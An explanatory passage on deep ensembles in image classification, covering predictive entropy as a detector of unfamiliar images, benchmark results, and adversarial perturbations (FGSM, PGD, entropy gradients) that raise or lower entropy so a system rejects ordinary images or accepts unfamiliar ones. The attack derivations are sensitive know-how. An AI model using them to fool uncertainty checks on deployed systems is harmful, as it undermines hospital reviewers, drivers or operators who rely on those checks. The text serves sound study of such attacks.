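# Adversarial attacks on the predictive entropy of deep ensembles in image classification

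## What is the predictive entropy of a deep ensemble, and how is it used to spot unfamiliar images?

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks trained separately on the same task, whose outputs are averaged into one prediction. In image classification, each output is a list of probabilities, one per class. The predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged list, and it measures how widely the prediction spreads over the classes. It is low when nearly all the probability lies on one class. Practitioners commonly treat high entropy as a warning that the image does not resemble the training data, and the system can then reject the image or pass it to a person. An adversarial attack on predictive entropy is a small change to the pixels, computed to raise or lower the entropy so that the system rejects an ordinary image or accepts an unfamiliar one.

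### From pixels to an averaged prediction

A classifier with K classes turns an image into K real numbers called logits, z₁ to z_K. The softmax function converts these into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax outputs are positive and add up to 1. Logits of (2, 1, 0) give roughly (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). Doubling them to (4, 2, 0) gives (0.87, 0.12, 0.02), which keeps the ranking but puts much more probability on the first class. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) points out that small additions to the logits can change the probabilities substantially because the exponential grows so fast. The formula also has no option for "none of these", so a network trained only on digits must divide all its probability among the digits even when the image is a photograph of a cat.

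Most later work follows the recipe of Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, which appeared at the NIPS conference in 2017. Each of M networks, the members, starts from its own random weights and goes through the whole training set in its own shuffled order. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the member gives to the correct class. At test time the ensemble's prediction is the plain mean of the members' probabilities:

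p̄_k = (1/M) Σ_m p_{m,k}

The recommended default is M = 5. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten, so most of the gain came from the first five. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried training each member on its own random resample of the data, the older way of making ensemble members differ, but this made the results worse. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct images, and neural networks do better with more data.

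Members of a deep ensemble share the same architecture and data, but different random starts lead them to make different predictions. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, studied this in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images of objects in ten classes. Two networks from different starts had weight vectors essentially at right angles to each other and disagreed on a sizeable share of labels, although they reached similar accuracy. Snapshots from a single training run made much more similar predictions, as did variants built around one finished network, for instance by switching off random units. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) similarly describes how different starts and batch orders reliably lead the members into different low-loss regions of weight space.

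The method is used in the hope that the ensemble's members will agree where the training data constrained their predictions and disagree elsewhere. But members with different weights that make different mistakes on ordinary images may still react similarly to an attacker's changes.

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, ahead of approximate Bayesian methods on accuracy, calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy) and the detection of unfamiliar images. They caution that this lead narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated, and that an ensemble of M networks takes M times as much compute to train and run. They also rate some single-network detectors as comparable on unfamiliar images. These detectors measure how far an image lies from the training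 data in the network's internal features.

### Entropy and its two parts

The predictive entropy is

H(p̄) = −Σ_k p̄_k ln p̄_k

where a class with zero probability contributes nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. H is 0 when all the probability lies on one class. It reaches its maximum, ln K, when the probability is equal across all K classes, as *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) notes for industrial images. For ten classes that maximum is about 2.303 nats, for a hundred about 4.605. An entropy of 1.5 is therefore a rather different reading on CIFAR-10 than on a hundred-class problem.

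There are two ways for the average to end up spread out. Each member may be undecided, or the members may be decided and contradict one another. A short derivation separates the two. Since p̄_k is the mean of the members' p_{m,k}, the entropy equals

H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_{m,k} ln p̄_k

Now write ln p̄_k as ln p_{m,k} − ln(p_{m,k}/p̄_k). The sum falls into two pieces:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_{m,k} ln(p_{m,k}/p̄_k)

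The first piece is the average of the members' entropies, and the second is the mutual information. The inner sum in the mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the average to one member, which measures how much the two probability distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the member's probabilities equal the average. The mutual information therefore measures how much the members disagree, and it is always zero for a single network.

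Take two members and three classes.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Member B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Average of A and B | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1.05 |

The predictive entropy of 1.05 is the sum of the members' average entropy, 0.88, and the mutual information, 0.17. The mutual information is also the mean of the two members' divergences from the average prediction, 0.18 for A and 0.16 for B. The total is close to the three-class maximum of 1.10. Most of it comes from the uncertainty in each member's own prediction, and their disagreement over the top class adds comparatively little.

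Predictive entropy alone cannot show where the uncertainty comes from. If both members of a two-member ensemble output (0.5, 0.5, 0), the entropy is 0.69 nats and the mutual information is zero. If one outputs (1, 0, 0) and the other (0, 1, 0), the average prediction and its entropy are the same, but the mutual information is 0.69 nats.

Researchers call the average member entropy *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from the data, and the mutual information *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, give the standard example of a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Every member can sensibly split its probability between the two, so the predictive entropy is high and the mutual information is low. A detector that uses only entropy flags this digit as unfamiliar,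 even though it is ordinary.

Mutual information also has weaknesses as a score. Andreas (2021) argues in an informal research note that a good classifier ought to output equal probabilities for an image that shows none of its classes. If every member does so, the entropy reaches its maximum and the disagreement vanishes, so a detector based on disagreement fails when the members behave as they should. Gillis and Trappenberg report a related criticism from earlier work, that mutual information stays low despite real disagreement when the members' predictions are diffuse but different. They also warn that the aleatoric and epistemic labels are a modelling convention and not a property of the data.

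Smith and Gal observe that the mutual information can never exceed the predictive entropy, because the average member entropy cannot be negative. An attacker who drives the predictive entropy close to zero therefore also drives the mutual information close to zero, so switching to mutual information would not help the defender.

### The threshold rule and its errors

To detect unfamiliar images, the system's operator picks a detection threshold τ and flags every image with H(p̄) > τ. A familiar image may score above τ, and the system then rejects an image it could have classified. An unfamiliar image may score below τ, and the system then assigns it one of the trained classes, which is necessarily wrong if the image shows none of them. Raising τ makes the first error rarer and the second more common. An attacker uses an entropy-raising attack to cause the first error and an entropy-lowering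 attack to cause the second.

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not require choosing a single threshold. The curve plots one group's acceptance rate against the other's as τ varies over its whole range. The area equals the chance that a randomly drawn unfamiliar image has a higher entropy than a randomly drawn familiar one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Hendrycks and Gimpel show that the AUROC is the same whichever group is labelled positive, as long as the sign of the score flips along with the labels.

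The choice of positive class does matter for the other common measure, the false-positive rate at 95% true positives. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, count the *familiar* images as positive, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), whereas in everyday usage a "positive" would be an alarm. With familiar images as positives, one sets τ so that 95% of them pass. The false-positive rate is then the share of unfamiliar images that also pass, so a lower rate is better.

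The same detector can look much better on one of the two measures than on the other. Liang and colleagues trained a single DenseNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and used its highest softmax probability as the score. Against cropped images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, its AUROC was 0.953, but at the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 34.7% of the unfamiliar ones.

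Neither figure reflects how rare unfamiliar images are in use. If 100 images in a stream of 10,000 are unfamiliar, the same detector flags about 65 of them along with 495 familiar ones, so almost nine in ten alarms are false. An attacker does not have to disrupt the ranking of all images and only needs to move one image's entropy across a fixed threshold.

Selective prediction uses the same rule for a slightly different purpose. The system answers only when its uncertainty is low enough, which reduces coverage (the share of images it answers) in exchange for higher accuracy on the images it does answer. Refusing is useful even on a familiar image if the classifier would have got it wrong. Researchers usually summarize the results with a risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate among answered images against coverage.

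### The usual datasets and the first results

No dataset covers everything a classifier might encounter, so experimenters use one dataset as the familiar images and another as the unfamiliar ones. They pair MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits, with notMNIST, which contains letters from different typefaces at the same image size. They pair CIFAR-10, which contains everyday objects and animals, with SVHN, a set of house number photographs, or with CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes are also everyday objects and animals.

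The last two pairs differ greatly in difficulty, so a success rate on SVHN does not carry over to CIFAR-100. *OpenOOD* (2022), a standard test suite, separates "near" datasets, which differ from the training data only in what the images show, from "far" ones, which also look obviously different. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it counts CIFAR-100 as near and SVHN as far, and *OODD* (2025) uses the same grouping.

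Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested predictive entropy on three such pairings. In the first, they trained networks with three hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST, then compared their entropy on MNIST test digits and notMNIST letters. They also compared the ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less computation because it runs one network several times while randomly switching off some of its units. Both methods gave low entropy on digits, but on letters the ensemble's entropy rose much faster with more members than dropout's did with more runs. Dropout still gave near-zero entropy for a cluster of letters, confidently classifying them as digits. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

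The same pattern appeared in ensembles trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10. When ensembles were trained only on the dog classes in ImageNet, their uncertainty estimates for the other classes improved as more networks were added.

These results established the method's reputation, but they are weaker evidence that entropy works as a detector than one might expect. The paper shows the entropies as histograms and reports no AUROC or error rate for them, so readers can see the two groups separate but can't tell how many letters a given threshold would accept. For comparison, Hendrycks and Gimpel had found an AUROC of 0.85 on MNIST against notMNIST, using one network and its top probability as the score.

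The 2017 experiment closest to practical use tested selective prediction. The team mixed MNIST digits with notMNIST letters, discarded every image whose top averaged probability fell below a cut-off, and measured accuracy on the rest. Dropout stayed inaccurate even at strict cut-offs because it gave some letters very high confidence, while the ensemble was much more accurate. In all of these tests, nobody had altered the unfamiliar images to influence the networks' predictions.

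### Perturbations, budgets and gradient steps

An adversarial perturbation δ is a change that an attacker adds to an image x to obtain x + δ, chosen for its effect on the network and kept small enough that a person would see the same picture. To make "small" exact, researchers set a perturbation budget ε and a norm, a way of measuring size. The two common norms are

- L∞ (the max-norm): no single pixel value may change by more than ε, so max_i |δ_i| ≤ ε
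- L2 (Euclidean length): √(Σ_i δ_i²) ≤ ε

A perturbation budget can be interpreted only if its norm and pixel scale are known. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. An L2 budget of 0.5 on the same scale allows a change of only about 2.3 steps per value if the attacker spreads it evenly, or half the full range if the attacker changes a single value. Although 0.5 is larger than 8/255 (about 0.031), the L∞ budget allows changes with an L2 length of up to about 1.74.

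To find a harmful δ, a white-box attacker, who has the networks' weights, uses the gradient of a loss ℓ with respect to the pixels. The gradient g gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value goes up. Over a small distance the loss rises by about Σ_i g_i δ_i. With each |δ_i| capped at ε, the best choice is to move every value by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. That is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed:

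x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ)

The estimated gain is ε Σ_i |g_i|, and the method works because many small contributions add up. If each of the 3,072 gradients has a size of only 0.01, a budget of 8/255 still raises the loss by nearly 1. Random noise of the same size has far less effect on the loss because its contributions mostly cancel.

FGSM takes a single step and trusts the gradient at the starting image. Networks curve, and after a full step that gradient may be out of date. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

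1. Start at x, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Move each pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the current gradient's sign.
3. Project back into the budget. For L∞ this means clipping each value to within ε of the original; for L2, shrinking δ if it has grown too long. Then clip to the valid pixel range.
4. Repeat, perhaps for 10 steps and perhaps for several hundred, and if need be restart from another random point.

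Under an L2 budget, the step in 2 usually follows the gradient scaled to a fixed length, instead of the gradient's sign. Against an ensemble, the attacker computes the loss on the averaged probabilities, so each step needs a gradient through all M members and takes M times as much computation. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. A longer attack may succeed where a 10-step attack fails, so every reported result should include the number of steps and restarts.

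The loss ℓ in these formulas can be any quantity that varies smoothly with the pixels, not just classification error. Liang and colleagues used such a step in their detector to *raise* the network's top probability, which doesn't require knowing the image's true class. The step was tiny, 0.0012 in their example. It tended to raise the top probability more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which helped to tell them apart.

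FGSM was also an optional part of the original ensemble recipe. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used it to add a perturbed copy of each training image, with ε at 1% of the input range (2.55 on a scale of 0 to 255). They intended this practice, known as adversarial training, to smooth the predicted probabilities around the training images. It improved the results on MNIST at every ensemble size, but on SVHN it helped a single network only slightly, and the benefit shrank as they added members.

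## How well does entropy separate familiar from unfamiliar images when nobody interferes?

Even on unaltered images, an entropy detector flags some familiar images as unfamiliar and accepts some unfamiliar ones as familiar. Some of these errors come from what entropy measures, and others from how networks behave away from their training data. An attacker only has to make these errors more frequent.

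### Ambiguous images and unfamiliar images

Suppose a five-member ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 rejects every image whose predictive entropy exceeds 0.5 nats. Given a blurred photograph of a cat that could pass for a dog, every member assigns 0.55 to cat, 0.40 to dog and splits the remaining 0.05 evenly among the other eight classes. The entropy is 0.95 nats, so the system rejects the image, although cat is a CIFAR-10 class. If the ensemble then receives a photograph of a tractor, which is not a CIFAR-10 class, and every member assigns 0.98 to truck and splits the rest evenly, the entropy is 0.14 nats and the system accepts the image.

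No entropy threshold can accept the cat and reject the tractor, because the tractor's entropy is no higher than the cat's. Mutual information is zero for both images, so it can't separate them either.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that using entropy to detect unfamiliar images confuses two kinds of doubt. Entropy measures label uncertainty, which is doubt about which of the trained classes is the right one. It is used as a stand-in for doubt about whether the image comes from the training distribution at all, which is what detecting unfamiliar images requires.

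Ordinary training does not require entropy to be higher on unfamiliar images, because the training loss covers only familiar, labelled ones. Two networks with identical outputs on the training images have the same loss, even if one spreads its probability across several classes when shown an unfamiliar tractor and the other assigns nearly all of it to "truck". Features that help to tell trucks from cats may respond just as strongly to a tractor, and the loss does not penalize a network for failing to distinguish tractors from trucks.

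Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on only the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 and then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. A detector using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class and allows for the spread of the features, reached an AUROC of only 0.537. Since a network computes its logits from these features, the overlap also weakens entropy as a detector.

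Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector never has the unfamiliar ones in advance. Even so, the classifier could not cleanly separate the harder datasets from ImageNet. A nonlinear classifier might find a boundary that a linear one misses, so they go slightly too far in treating the remaining error as irreducible, but finding that boundary would still require examples of the unfamiliar images.

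Li and colleagues list ensembling among the remedies that don't solve the problem. Training five networks on the same labels gives none of them a reason to tell dogs from cats. Their different random starts may still lead them to give different answers on a dog, but the training loss doesn't guarantee it. However, Li and colleagues accept that simple scores based on the logits remain highly competitive on benchmarks. Their argument shows that entropy can fail, but how badly it fails depends on the images.

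### Confidence far from the training data

One might expect a network to become less certain as an image moves further from anything in its training set. For a large family of networks the opposite happens, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved. A ReLU network uses the function max(0, t) between its layers. This function consists of two straight pieces, so the whole network consists of flat pieces as well. It divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant:

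z_k(x) = v_k · x + a_k

Now multiply an input x by a growing factor α, which moves it along a straight line away from the origin. The line cannot leave a convex region and come back to it later, and there are only finitely many regions, so beyond some α the line stays in a single region for good. There the gap between two logits is

z_k(αx) − z_l(αx) = α (v_k − v_l) · x + (a_k − a_l)

The constants stay fixed while the first term grows with α, so the lead of the class with the largest v_k · x over every other class grows without limit. Its softmax probability therefore tends to 1, and the entropy of the single network tends to zero. If its lead over the second-ranked class grows by 0.5 per unit of α and the constants are equal, the odds in its favor are 1.6 to 1 at α = 1 and about 22,000 to 1 at α = 20.

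The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided no two classes have identical v_k in the region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network. Dividing all the logits by a constant "temperature", a common correction for overconfidence, only delays the effect.

The result is less severe for an ensemble, because each member becomes certain, but not necessarily of the same class. Far enough out, the averaged probability of each class is the fraction of members that predict it. With five members, the limiting entropy is 0 if all five agree, 0.50 nats for a four-to-one split, 0.67 for three to two, and ln 5 = 1.61 if every member predicts a different class. Even the three-to-two split has lower entropy than the ambiguous cat. All of this entropy is mutual information, since each member's own entropy has vanished. Averaging can therefore keep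 the entropy above zero where a single network's would vanish, but only if the members disagree.

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, proved a related result for ensembles. They scaled one input value at a time and showed that predictive entropy and mutual information settle at fixed levels, as long as every logit of every member keeps changing with each input value. Moving an input further from the data then gives no stronger sign that it is unfamiliar. The fixed levels appeared to depend on how much the members disagreed, although the paper left the exact relation open.

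In experiments on a two-dimensional toy dataset, an ordinary ensemble had wide regions of constant uncertainty, and an ensemble trained to encourage differences between its members had fewer. The plot for the ordinary ensemble used the variance of the class probabilities, while the other plot used mutual information, so the difference may not come from the training alone.

Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and an image cannot be scaled indefinitely. To test how much of the effect remains, they multiplied random noise by the smallest α that brought a network to 99.9% confidence. The median α was 1.5 for a small convolutional network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They then clipped the scaled noise back into the valid range. For all four training datasets, at least 98.7% of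 the clipped images still received more than 95% confidence. At α = 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the pixel values to 1, so these images are mostly white with scattered darker specks.

Real photographs from other datasets produced milder overconfidence. The same CIFAR-10 network gave its top class an average probability of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.800 on SVHN house numbers and 0.764 on CIFAR-100. With that probability as the score, the AUROC was 0.850 against SVHN and 0.856 against CIFAR-100. SVHN is the "far" dataset of the two, but its images were no easier to detect.

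### Does disagreement between members reveal unfamiliar images?

If deep ensembles work because their members disagree on images unlike the training data, mutual information should be good at detecting unfamiliar images. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this on images much larger than CIFAR's. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and compared several scores on nine unfamiliar datasets, ranging from related ImageNet classes to medical images and random noise.

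| Score | Networks | Mean AUROC | Mean false-positive rate | False-positive rate on iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 0.860 | 62.1% | 59.2% |
| Predictive entropy | 5 | 0.882 | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| Average member entropy | 5 | 0.881 | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| Mutual information | 5 | 0.835 | 78.8% | 90.1% |
| Energy | 1 | 0.886 | 47.7% | 46.2% |
| Averaged energy | 5 | 0.902 | 43.4% | 40.1% |

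The false-positive rates are at a true-positive rate of 95%, and the means cover all nine datasets. iNaturalist is a collection of plant and animal photographs.

Xia and Bouganis describe mutual information as 30–40% worse than single-network entropy on some datasets, meaning percentage points. On iNaturalist the rate rose from 59.2% to 90.1%, which is 31 points, or 52% in relative terms. The gap was about 15 points on Caltech-45, a set of object photographs, and 2 points on ImageNet classes closely related to the familiar ones.

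Mutual information failed much as Andreas had argued it would, because the individual members were uncertain about most of the unfamiliar images and so had little room to disagree. With 200 classes, predictive entropy is at most 5.30 nats, so if the members' entropies average 4.5 nats, mutual information is at most 0.8. For an ensemble of M members, mutual information also cannot exceed ln M, or 1.61 nats for five members, regardless of the number of classes.

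For the same reason, the predictive entropy on these images was mostly average member entropy. Adding the disagreement between members helped on Textures, a dataset of surface patterns, but raised the false-positive rate by five points on iNaturalist.

The exception was ImageNet-O, where mutual information was the best score. This dataset contains unfamiliar photographs selected because a trained ResNet classified them with high confidence. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the ensemble members were individually confident on these images, so their predictions could differ more. This matters for attacks because a confident mistake by one network does not always carry over to the others. However, the photographs are unaltered and were not chosen to fool five networks at once.

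Why, then, do ensembles detect unfamiliar images better than single networks? Xia and Bouganis propose treating each member as a separate detector that sorts images into familiar and unfamiliar. The members make different sorting mistakes, so averaging their scores cancels some of them, just as averaging class probabilities improves classification. To formalise this, they convert each member's score into a probability that the image is unfamiliar. Jensen's inequality then gives

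−ln((1/M) Σ_m P_m) ≤ −(1/M) Σ_m ln P_m

where P_m is the probability that member m gives to the correct answer, familiar or unfamiliar. The averaged detector's log-loss is never higher than the members' average log-loss. The inequality does not promise that the ensemble beats its best member, and it does not concern AUROC. It also covers the average of the members' entropies, not the entropy of their averaged prediction, although the two performed almost identically in these tests.

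If ensembling works by averaging detectors, better detectors should make a better ensemble. Xia and Bouganis therefore averaged the energy score, −ln Σ_k exp(z_k), which is low when the logits are large. Energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. For example, logits of (12, 10, 10) and (2, 0, 0) give the same probabilities and entropy, but energies of −12.24 and −2.24.

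Averaged energy gave the best mean results in the comparison. The choice of score mattered more than the number of networks, since energy from one network had a mean false-positive rate ten points lower than predictive entropy from five. On the closely related ImageNet classes, however, the ensemble's AUROC was higher with predictive entropy (0.797) than with averaged energy (0.776).

### Benchmark results from 2025 and 2026

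Deep ensembles are still among the best methods for separating familiar from unfamiliar images when the images are small. Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, compared a five-member deep ensemble with seven other methods on CIFAR-10, using version 1.5 of the OpenOOD test suite. The ensemble's AUROC was 0.911 on the near datasets and 0.946 on the far ones, ahead of six of the seven, including Mahalanobis distance (0.880 and 0.933). It also classified familiar images most accurately, at 96.6%. But at an AUROC of 0.911, the ensemble ranks about one in eleven random pairs of a near and a familiar image in the wrong order, even without an attack.

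Only Quint's own method, Perturb-and-Correct, did better, with 0.916 and 0.951. It starts from a single trained network, randomly changes the weights of a hidden layer, and refits the next layer so that the outputs on 1,024 training images stay nearly the same. Repeating this produced 50 members that agree on familiar images and may disagree on others. The method's score is the predictive entropy of the members' averaged probabilities, so entropy gave the best result in this comparison, though with members that share almost all their weights. Quint does not name the score used for the deep ensemble in the main text. Perturb-and-Correct also had ten times as many members as the deep ensemble, but they took under two minutes to build after the base network had trained for more than two hours.

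Entropy did less well on ImageNet with all 1,000 classes. Quint built 20 members from a pretrained vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Their predictive entropy reached an AUROC of 0.765 on near datasets and 0.879 on far ones, while Mahalanobis distance on the original network's features reached 0.788 and 0.926 without an ensemble. The test included no deep ensemble, so we don't know whether separately trained transformers would have matched Mahalanobis distance.

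Direct comparisons are scarce partly because of how researchers use OpenOOD. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) follows the usual protocol, in which every detector uses the same frozen classifier, a ResNet-18 for the smaller benchmarks and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. This makes the comparison between scores fair but excludes methods that need several trained networks.

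The ranking of single-network detectors changes with the dataset. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that only its own method placed in the top three on all four OpenOOD benchmarks. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes strong dataset-specific biases in several existing detectors. Both papers propose new methods, so their comparisons may be biased towards making older ones look inconsistent, but the variation agrees with what Xia and Bouganis found for energy and entropy.

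Disagreement-based scores have not outperformed the alternatives either. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested a score that measures how much a network's output distribution changes when its weights vary, a quantity related to mutual information. The score was competitive on the CIFAR benchmarks but did not beat the best detectors. Combining scores has shown more promise. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) merged several recent scores and reported better results than existing single-network detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. This would be expected if ensembles help by averaging detectors with different weaknesses, and it suggests that a defender need not rely on entropy alone.

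## How can a small change to an image raise or lower the entropy?

An attacker can raise or lower the entropy on either a familiar or an unfamiliar image. The attacker's gain differs greatly between these four cases.

### What each attack does to a system that refuses uncertain images

Raising the entropy of a familiar image causes a false alarm that a person has to deal with. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes a doctor who relies on a program to outline tumours and checks the uncertain outlines more carefully. If an attacker makes every outline uncertain, the doctor has unnecessary work and may eventually ignore the program. Ledda and colleagues class this as an attack on availability.

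Lowering the entropy of an unfamiliar image leads a system to accept a prediction it should reject. *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car trained on ordinary road scenes. Scenes in extreme weather look very different, so the car's vision system should report high uncertainty. An attacker who alters the camera images can make the system treat them as ordinary scenes and act on a wrong prediction. Ledda and colleagues give the example of police who monitor a crowd with an automatic counter. In bad light the count may be too low, and the officers would normally ignore it because of its high uncertainty.

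An attacker gains by lowering the entropy of images that the classifier gets wrong or is uncertain about. If the attacker pushes the entropy of the blurred cat described earlier below the threshold, the system answers by itself and may label the cat a dog. Lowering the entropy of a familiar image changes nothing if the system already accepts the image and classifies it correctly.

Raising the entropy of an unfamiliar image gains the attacker little, because the system should reject the image anyway. If the system would have accepted a tractor as a truck, the attack prevents that mistake, though somebody then has one more image to review.

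Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, point out that an attacker needs no labels to raise the uncertainty of all images or lower it for all of them. An attacker who knows no medicine could therefore overload a hospital by raising the uncertainty of every image. The attacker does need the true labels to raise uncertainty only on correctly classified images and lower it only on misclassified ones.

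Most adversarial attacks aim to change the predicted class. The attacks described here don't need to, but changes in class and entropy often occur together. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) ran three standard label-changing attacks on CLIP, a network that matches images to text, with a budget of 1/255 and 100 steps. On most of 16 datasets, both accuracy and entropy fell, so CLIP became more confident while making more mistakes. Attacks that cause mistakes can also raise entropy. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) shows attacked MNIST digits on which an undefended network spreads its probability over more classes and gives less of it to the correct one.

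### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write H(x + δ) for the ensemble's predictive entropy on the perturbed image. An entropy-lowering attack looks for

min H(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

and an entropy-raising attack looks for the maximum over the same set. Ledda and colleagues combine the two by minimising γ · H(x + δ), with γ = 1 to lower the entropy and γ = −1 to raise it.

In a 2024 paper, Ledda and colleagues introduced the "uncertainty span" of an image, which is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker can reach from it. (Their formal definition swaps the minimum and maximum, but the surrounding text and the losses use the correct order.) Suppose an image has an entropy of 0.3 nats and the attacker can move that entropy anywhere between 0.05 and 1.2. The span is 1.15, and the attacker can choose whether the system accepts the image for any threshold inside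 that range. A gradient attack may miss the true extremes, so the span it measures is a lower bound on the true span.

The attacker only needs the entropy to cross the threshold τ, but this yes-or-no outcome is hard to optimise directly. Almost every tiny change to the pixels leaves it the same, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere and can't be used to choose how to change the image. Zeng and colleagues meet the same problem with a threshold on the top probability and replace the objective with a smooth loss.

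Deep ensembles are convenient to attack because they have a small, fixed number of members, so the attacker can run all of them and compute the exact gradient. A Bayesian neural network averages over infinitely many weight settings, so *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) has to estimate the gradient from random samples. For some losses, the obvious estimate is biased and needs a correction.

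### The gradient of the entropy

The gradient with respect to the pixels has two parts. Let z_mj be member m's logit for class j. The chain rule gives

∇ₓH = Σ_m Σ_j (∂H/∂z_mj) ∇ₓ z_mj

The factor ∇ₓ z_mj describes how the pixels affect the logit, and software computes it by working backwards through the network. The factor ∂H/∂z_mj can be worked out by hand. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017), which uses entropy as a training penalty, notes that this derivative is simple for one network. Where training uses such a gradient to change the weights, an attack keeps them fixed and changes the image.

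For an ensemble, start with the averaged probability p̄_k. Differentiating H = −Σ_k p̄_k ln p̄_k gives

∂H/∂p̄_k = −(ln p̄_k + 1)

Changing member m's logit for class j affects all of that member's probabilities, because they must still add up to 1. Since the member contributes 1/M of the average,

∂p̄_k/∂z_mj = (1/M) p_mk (1[k = j] − p_mj)

where 1[k = j] is 1 if k equals j and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the two expressions and summing over k gives

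∂H/∂z_mj = −(1/M) p_mj [(ln p̄_j + 1) − Σ_k p_mk (ln p̄_k + 1)]

The member's probabilities add up to 1, so the two ones cancel:

∂H/∂z_mj = −(1/M) p_mj [ln p̄_j − Σ_k p_mk ln p̄_k]

With a single network, the sum in the brackets equals −H and the gradient becomes −p_j (ln p_j + H). *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) derives the same formula and notes that the gradient acts on every class, not just the top-ranked ones.

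The bracket compares class j's averaged log-probability with the typical value across the classes to which member m assigns high probability. Increasing class j's logit concentrates the prediction and lowers the entropy if class j is above that value, but spreads the prediction out and raises the entropy if it is below.

The gradient is zero at both ends of the entropy scale. If member m is fully confident in class c, the leading factor p_mj is zero for every other class. For class c, the sum in the brackets reduces to ln p̄_c, so the bracketed term is zero. At the other end, if the averaged prediction is uniform, ln p̄_j is the same for every class and the bracketed term is zero for every member. The members need not be uniform for this to happen. For example, outputs of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) average to (0.5, 0.5), where the entropy is at its maximum.

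This is a problem for the attacker because attacks usually start from those points. An entropy-raising attack typically starts with a familiar image on which the ensemble is nearly certain, while an entropy-lowering attack starts with an unfamiliar image, for which a well-behaved ensemble's prediction is close to uniform.

*Confidence Falls Short* (2026) calculates how weak the gradient's effect is near a uniform prediction when a classifier is trained to have low entropy. When the distance from uniform halves, the gradient halves too. A training step proportional to the gradient then lowers the entropy by only a quarter as much, since both the slope and the step are half as large.

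If every member of an ensemble is certain of its prediction but they disagree on the class, the ensemble's entropy is high and its gradient is still zero. An attacker therefore can't use the gradient to find a change to the image that lowers the entropy.

### Losses that stand in for the entropy

Attackers therefore often optimise a surrogate loss, which is easier to optimise than the entropy and moves it in the desired direction. To lower the entropy, the usual choice is the cross-entropy to the currently predicted class c:

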